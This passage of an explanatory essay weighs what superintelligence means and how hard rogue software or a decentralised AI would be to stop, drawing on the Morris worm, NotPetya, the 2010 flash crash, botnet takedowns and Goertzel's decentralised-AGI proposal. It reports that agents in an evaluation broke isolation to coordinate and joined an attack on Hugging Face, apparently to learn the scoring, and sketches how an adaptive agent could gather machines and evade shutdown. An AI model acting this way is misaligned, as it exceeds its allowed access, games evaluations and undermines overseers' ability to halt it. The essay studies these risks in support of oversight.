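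The effect of this bandwidth is harder to determine. Yudkowsky suggests that some problems might require one big brain rather than any number of small ones talking to each other. If an AI solves a problem that people have failed to solve, that alone won't show that people could never have solved it, or that bandwidth made the difference.

Copying is an advantage because a company that needs a thousand more experienced engineers has to find or train them, while an AI developer can copy a trained model as soon as it has the machines. But the copies don't automatically work well together, as Kim and colleagues showed when they found mixed results for teams of agents.

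Companies can reorganise themselves, but they can't redesign their employees' brains, and Yudkowsky thinks that when companies try to improve themselves, they often just create bureaucracy. An AI system is entirely software, so it could in principle rewrite any part of itself. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites the widespread use of coding agents such as Claude Code as a sign that superintelligence may become possible. AI companies also use these agents in their own research. This is already more than a company can do to its employees' brains, but people still direct the work, and nobody knows how quickly the improvements would continue without them.

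### A person who uses AI

Companies and individuals can use AI, so every improvement in AI may also make its human competitors more capable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this makes it misleading to compare AI with people who don't use it. On this view, an AI should be compared with a person who has AI. They are more interested in power, the ability to change one's environment, than in intelligence. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, rather than their biology.

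Grace similarly argued that an AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. The philosopher Andy Clark goes further in *Mind Unlimited*, arguing that people who adopt new cognitive tools become different thinking systems, with potentially unlimited understanding.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) argues that testing an AI model without the tools it normally uses is like testing a literate person without letting them write anything down. Researchers who compare a model with a person should let both use their usual tools.

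This comparison could become impossible for an AI to win. A beginner who copies every move from a chess program plays as well as the program but contributes nothing. If the beginner's results count as human ability, no chess program can exceed people. A fairer test would also compare the AI working alone with the person and the AI working together. If the pair does no better, the person adds nothing to the performance, though they may still matter because they choose the goal or take responsibility.

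Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this problem by making specific predictions. They accept that AI has far surpassed people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with "simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. If a human team did keep up, such simple tools couldn't fully explain its success.

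The blogger Scott Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts. He saw no reason to think evolution had stopped at the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this misses their point, because they had never claimed someone from the savanna could predict an election. Human forecasters have improved through training, data and tools, and can continue to improve.

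Both sides are partly right. Alexander's argument works against the view that the unaided brain is close to perfect, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold that view. Their prediction depends on how much it is possible to improve on a well-equipped human team, which Grace calls "headroom". They think such a team can already get close to the "irreducible error", the part of the uncertainty that no forecaster could remove with the available data. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because people can already play it perfectly, and chaotic systems such as the weather limit every forecaster. Grace guesses that many other tasks have plenty, but considers the question open.

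A reader of Grace's essay raised a different objection, that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together should be better than a person working with one AI. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects tools to help people keep up with AI. The conclusion doesn't always follow, because a person may know things that both AIs lack, while two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. But the person's advantage shrinks if the AIs learn what the person knows.

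Grace also lists reasons why an AI agent might beat a person with an equally capable tool. There may be no such tool, if training always happens to produce agents. An agent can keep the final goal in mind at every step, whereas a tool handles only its part of the job. And using an ability in one's own mind is smoother than using a separate tool. She thinks this last advantage matters mostly for quick, minor tasks, since someone making a major financial decision has time to get out a calculator.

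### Are institutions already superintelligent?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, accepts the supposedly absurd conclusion in the objection about companies. At a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures already display superintelligence because they can do things that individuals can't. If he is right, superintelligence has existed for thousands of years.

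Weyl's example was Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers information about the wider production process that helped them improve their own part of it. No worker could learn everything about making a car, so managers had to judge which information mattered most. The example shows that an organisation can become more capable without more people or machines, a possibility that the resources argument does not account for.

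Weyl and Bostrom disagree partly about what "superintelligence" means. Weyl compares institutions with individuals, while Bostrom compares a collective superintelligence with every cognitive system that exists today, including institutions. A company can therefore be superintelligent in Weyl's sense but not in Bostrom's, and both can be right about what the company can do.

Weyl also proposes judging a technological system's intelligence less by whether it completes tasks as a person would than by whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information according to an internal logic. Passing this test can't be enough by itself, since Bitcoin's software does something similar whenever it adjusts its target.

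Calling institutions superintelligent also weakens the claim that AI is something new. Weyl describes artificial superintelligence as another way to map and extend human social relationships. An AI might then be superintelligent in the same sense as a democracy and differ from it mainly in the ways Yudkowsky lists.

### All of humanity

Grace argues that human power doesn't come mainly from individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from everything people discovered and built in the time between them.

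A single person is a poor guide to what an AI would have to beat. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any person to produce better weapons than a whole society can.

However, an AI could learn from the same society. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, so a large number of them could be formidable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes superintelligence as such a group, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to *Superintelligence and Law*, he imagines countless AI models that work together and complete weeks-long tasks without supervision. This compares AI with a country instead of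 a person, and the comparison depends on the quality of each model as well as the number of models.

It isn't clear how much more a larger number of researchers would achieve. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists had grown. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't read or use most of what their colleagues produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, said that each of his experiments had to be much harder than the last. The first reader hadn't published his analysis, and both explanations fit the trend he claimed. If poor organisation is the cause, a million AI researchers might add little unless they are better organised.

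For some tasks, though, the best individual is the right comparison. Grace imagines ranking mathematical problems by difficulty. If several people can solve problems at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10, then humanity as a whole can't solve one either. The first AI to reach level 10 would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would have surpassed humanity as a whole. This assumes that mathematicians can't reach level 10 by working together, which is more plausible for a problem that depends on a single insight than for one they can divide up. Checking contracts is easy to divide, so an AI that outperforms the best lawyer by a factor of 5,000 still doesn't outperform 10,000 lawyers.

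## Does the danger depend on the system being intelligent?

A program can do a lot of damage without outperforming people at tasks that need thought. On 2 November 1988, the Morris worm, named after the student who wrote it, began copying itself across the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. It destroyed no files, but it kept making copies until infected computers had little capacity left for anything else.

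*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how the worm reached thousands of computers overnight. Nobody knows exactly how many. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly comes from taking an estimate that 10% of the machines at one university were infected and applying it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number at 1,000 to 3,000 and the cost at $100,000 to $10 million.

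The worm could infect only two types of computer, and it relied on particular software flaws and lax security. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, posted repairs for the flaws by late the next day, and most sites were free of the worm two days after it appeared. The damage was also small because the program did nothing to the files it could reach. Experts cited by GAO said a few changes could have made it erase those files.

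NotPetya, a malicious program from June 2017, did far more harm. It hit targets in Ukraine and then spread uncontrolled between corporate networks, affecting dozens of unrelated companies, including the shipping firm Maersk (The Maritime Executive, *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack*). The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, could not use its computers for surgery, radiology and heart patients for about a week, or its administrative computers for almost a month. The news site CyberScoop reports estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion. The charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack remain allegations.

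NotPetya's spread was limited, though this did little to help its victims. It ran only on Windows and moved mainly through the private networks of organisations and their partners, so most of the world's computers never encountered it. It also soon disabled infected machines, which left each one little time to infect others.

### Two minutes to the bottom of the market

As far as investigators could tell at first, the flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened without a malicious program. That afternoon, US share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* from the SEC, the US stock market regulator.

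Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, blames a combination of causes. Chilton was a commissioner at the CFTC, which regulates futures (contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now). Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and buyers were becoming scarce. An investment firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts based on a share index, worth over $4 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

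Under this simple rule, the program sold faster when trading was busier, even if the extra trading was only other programs passing the same contracts back and forth. In one period of 14 seconds, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other traders' programs stopped buying, and the fall in prices spread from futures to shares because many firms traded both.

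An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that their price rose by more than 40 points, or about 4%, in the three minutes after trading resumed. Some individual shares had fallen much further than the market, a few of them to one cent. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those just before the plunge. People who had sold at a smaller loss still lost money. (The causes remain in dispute. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.)

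No program involved in the crash had to understand the market as a whole. Each followed its own rule, and the rules interacted badly and so fast that people had little time to intervene. The five-second pause worked because an exchange could stop all trading in those contracts at once.

### Does spreading a program out make it hard to stop?

Nobody could pause the whole internet in 1988, because each site managed its own computers. GAO found that this decentralised management slowed the response to that year's worm. People who discovered the worm did not know whom to tell. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about repairs and had no specialist on site to judge which advice was right. Many sites disconnected to protect themselves, which made it harder to hear about the repairs. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied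 repairs for the two main flaws.

Decentralisation also had advantages. Each site could disconnect without asking permission, and because sites had chosen different computers, a program written for two types of machine could not infect them all.

In that case the defenders were decentralised, but criminal networks are often more centralised than they look. A botnet, for example, is a network of many infected devices that an operator controls, usually without their owners' knowledge. The operator can use it to flood a website with so much traffic that real visitors cannot reach it.

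In March 2026, authorities acted against four botnets that together had infected more than three million devices, mostly things like webcams, video recorders and home routers. Their operators sold access to other criminals, who launched hundreds of thousands of attacks. The US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second. If all three million devices had joined one such attack, each would have needed to send only about 10 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage. The number of machines matters a great deal here because it makes an extremely simple action very harmful.

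Those devices were all over the world, but their instructions came through a much smaller set of internet domains and servers. US authorities seized some of these, and police in Canada and Germany took action against the people who ran the botnets. The authorities did not need to reach each of the three million devices. The botnets were distributed but not decentralised, so having millions of spare devices gave them little protection against losing the servers that all the devices relied on.

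Another operation disrupted SocksEscort, a criminal service that had infected thousands of routers, including home routers. The US Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* reports that the US government seized just a few dozen domains.

These operations may not end the problem for good. The US Department of Justice describes the March operation as an attempt to limit or eliminate the botnets' ability to attack. Devices with the same weaknesses may still be in people's homes, and a new operator could try to take them over. The department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* reports that services selling this kind of attack have continued to spread in recent years.

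A fully decentralised system would be harder to stop, because seizing a few servers would not be enough. Bitcoin is an example, but it survives mainly because many people want it to and pay for the machines and electricity. A botnet runs on machines whose owners would remove it if they knew it was there. Decentralisation removes the single point at which someone could switch a system off, but the system still needs hardware, power and a network connection, so it depends on people who either supply these willingly or don't notice that it is using theirs.

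### Who supplies the machines?

A threat model is an account of what could cause harm, how, and what might prevent it. For any of these systems, it should include where the machines come from and what happens when someone tries to take them away.

| System | Where its machines come from | What happens if someone blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home | Volunteers offer them | The organisers can look for more volunteers |
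| The selling program of 2010 | The firm that used it supplied them | It sells again when trading resumes |
| Bitcoin | Miners buy them in the hope of profit | Other miners carry on |
| Morris worm | It took them over by a fixed rule | It kept trying the same methods |
| Botnet | Its operators infect other people's devices | The operators may rebuild it |
| A capable AI agent (hypothetical) | Its operator supplies them, or the agent obtains more | The agent may plan another way |

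The worm and the hypothetical agent can both obtain machines that nobody gave them. But the worm's author chose its methods in advance, so once people repaired the flaws and changed their passwords, it had no other way to spread. A capable agent could work out why an attempt had failed and look for another way to get what it needed.

The number of machines a worm has infected matters less than how many more each one infects before its owner cleans it up. Suppose a worm has infected 1,000 machines. If each infects two more, the number of infected machines doubles every round. If a repair reduces that to an average of 0.5, the number halves every round, and only about one infected machine is left after ten rounds.

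If the worm had infected a million machines before the repair, it would have lasted about twenty rounds, only ten more than with a thousand machines. It would have done much more damage, but it would still have died out. A program that could find a new weakness might raise the average above one again and recover from a handful of machines.

Ordinary malicious software often adapts, because the people behind it change the code, rent new servers and choose new victims. A botnet together with its operators is already an intelligent adversary. An AI agent could adapt without those people. It might respond at any hour, in many places at once, and continue after police had arrested whoever started it. Arresting a botnet's operators removes the part of the system that can make new plans, so arrests may achieve much less if the program itself does the planning.

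But a very capable model is harder to hide than a worm. Covenant-72B has 144 gigabytes of parameters, far more than a webcam or home router can hold. Three million devices could in principle share the model by storing 48 kilobytes each, but they would have to exchange messages over home connections to produce every word. Smaller models fit on a laptop. An agent on a cheap device could also use a large model in a data centre, but the data centre's operator could then cut it off.

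The danger a system poses depends on what it can affect as well as how well it can plan. A chess program with access only to a chessboard is harmless however well it plays, but even a mediocre trading program can do harm if it has $4 billion of contracts to sell.

### What have AI agents done so far?

After an investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It also reported that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

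This is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate in ways their operator did not intend, but much weaker evidence that they could survive against their operator's wishes. The agents depended on models that OpenAI was running, so the company could stop them once it knew what was happening. METR also thought that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation was scored, which is different from trying to obtain machines and keep running. But OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible only about a week after the attack ended, so its ability to switch them off was of little use during the attack.

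The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *RepliBench* (2025) that leading models could do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves to new machines, but struggled with others and did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

Tests like these are hard to use for prediction. Errors compound, so a model that completes each of ten stages 80% of the time, independently, will get through all ten in a single attempt only about 11% of the time. An agent that can retry would do better. A controlled test also leaves out much of the opposition that an escaped system would face, such as companies that close suspicious accounts and owners who notice that their machines are busy. That could make the results too alarming, though they could also be too reassuring because AI has improved a great deal since 2025.

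Neither result shows an agent keeping itself running for months while people search for it. That would be the best evidence of real-world persistence, but no one should wait for it before taking precautions.

### Would decentralised AI be safer?

Running a capable agent on a decentralised system seems like a bad idea if the agent could adapt when people tried to stop it. But the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that an open, decentralised network is the safest realistic route to AGI. He has a stake in the answer, because he leads work on Hyperon, an AI framework that he wants to run on such a network.

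Goertzel's argument begins with whether anyone will be able to keep AGI under central control. Proposals to pause AI development generally assume that the most powerful systems need huge data centres, which governments can find and monitor. Goertzel expects Hyperon to run on scattered, ordinary machines. He says that if AGI can run that way, there is no central point to control and nobody can enforce a pause. The choice would then be between a well-designed decentralised system and a badly designed one.

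He gives several reasons to think that a good design could be safe. Hyperon combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, so people could inspect how it reached a conclusion, step by step, whereas they have to infer much more from a large language model's behaviour. Many independent participants could look for faults and correct them in public. The network's goals would also be some mixture of its participants' goals. He considers that closer to the general good than the goals of a company, which serves its shareholders, or of a state, which serves its own power.

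The obvious danger is that someone will copy the system and use it to do harm. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train away its safeguards. Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes making the network far more capable than any piece a person could steal, by splitting the part that chooses the next step of reasoning into encrypted shares on many machines. A large enough group of machines would have to cooperate to use that part, and no machine would ever hold all of it. A thief who copied one machine would therefore not get the ability that made the network powerful.

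Goertzel acknowledges several gaps in this plan. Someone could watch the network's outputs for a long time and train an imitation. A group with legitimate access could still use the system for something harmful. The protection would be weak at first, before the network had learned much worth protecting. He writes that decentralisation "doesn't, in itself, fully solve anything" and that the network would still need working human governance. In the earlier essay, he also admits that the richest participants could capture that governance, and that no design makes it easy to prevent an irreversible harm such as the release of an engineered virus.

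Goertzel's premise about chokepoints does not describe today's most powerful AI, which still comes from large, visible data centres. He presents AGI on ordinary machines as something his team hopes to achieve. If the team fails, monitoring large data centres could remain useful for some time. His defence against copying also assumes that the network will gain a great deal from its size. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did no better on average than single agents. That result doesn't refute Goertzel, because Hyperon is a different kind of system, but he still needs to show that size would give it an advantage.

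The main worry on the other side is that nobody could correct or halt a decentralised AI that went wrong. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy agreed that it would not be enough for 90% of companies to install a shut-off button if the other 10% ran dangerous systems without one. He was discussing separate companies, but a network with thousands of owners could have the same problem if most switched off their machines and the rest kept the system going. Even if every owner eventually agreed to stop, reaching that agreement would take time. The futures exchange could halt trading automatically in 2010, while the people fighting the Morris worm spent much of their time working out whom to talk to.

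Goertzel's design could require broad approval before the system did anything especially dangerous. This would be a safeguard if the governance worked, but if the wrong people gained control, his protection against copying would become a problem. Other participants were able to restart Covenant AI's abandoned projects because the code was public. Members of Goertzel's network might be unable to leave with a corrected copy, because the most valuable part of the system would work only with the cooperation of the group they wanted to leave.

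Central control can also fail, because the person able to shut the system down may not want to. A company could lose a lot of money by shutting down its best system, and a government might prefer to use the system against its rivals. The worry that a system can't be halted is therefore a good reason to have an operator, but not much of a reason to have only one.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, suggests an intermediate arrangement in which several non-profit, non-governmental labs would work together to defend democracy and protect people against rogue AI, under strong international and democratic oversight. Having several labs would avoid both a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of power. If each lab ran its own machines, it could also shut them down, an advantage over a network with no one in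 charge. The labs would still have to agree before all of them stopped, and they couldn't switch off anyone else's AI.
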